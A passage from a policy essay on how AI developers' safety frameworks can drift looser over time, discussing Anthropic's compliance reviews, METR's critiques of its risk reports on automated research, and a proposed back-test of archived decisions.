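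Scorers can guard against their own drift the way a developer does when replacing a test suite. Whenever they change their criteria, they should rescore the oldest frameworks under the new criteria and publish both sets of scores. They could also mix a few old frameworks, with names and dates removed, into each new round of scoring. SaferAI's researchers have made rescoring easier by publishing their reasons for all 780 scores.

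### Reviews already in place

Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Under the policy, this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check, for example, that the Board approved each amendment and that risk reports appeared on time. These checks are useful because drift can begin with a skipped approval. But a developer could keep raising its trigger, with the board's approval each time, and still pass every review.

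A compliance review can even lead to a looser standard. When Anthropic checked its compliance in 2024, it listed four shortfalls and changed the rule in three cases. Two were the late evaluations and the replaced autonomy tasks. In the third, it dropped a sixfold safety margin that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish. That change was sensible because Anthropic had no reliable way to measure the margin, but a company that responds to breaches by relaxing its rules will look more compliant every year.

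In its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

Much of the problem was the survey of 16 employees. METR criticised its framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. The mistake makes little difference to the result, but readers could not have found it without the underlying responses. METR added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

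METR accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. METR's updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, anticipated changes to Anthropic's report but still found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

Judging the evidence separately from the conclusion is very useful for detecting drift. While models remain fairly harmless, a developer can keep reaching correct verdicts on weaker and weaker evidence. This causes harm only when the developer clears a dangerous model on similarly weak evidence. A series of reviews like METR's could reveal the decline earlier, especially if reviewers judged every report against the same written test of adequate evidence.

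METR's review of one section of one report can't show drift across versions. Its November review of the next report, which found an estimate almost exactly at the threshold, starts a series. But Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, though thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August report by the time Anthropic published it.

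None of these checks would reliably detect a criterion that loosens slowly. The compliance reviewer does not look at outcomes. Under the policy, reviewers of risk reports assess the quality of the evidence and reasoning, not how the case would have been decided under earlier versions. SaferAI's researchers compare versions but cannot see the decisions.

Anthropic could close much of this gap by adding a back-test to its yearly compliance review, in which the reviewer decides each archived case under both the original text and the current text. Twenty cases would require only 40 decisions. Anthropic could then publish the number of reversals in each direction and the reason for each, without revealing any test questions.
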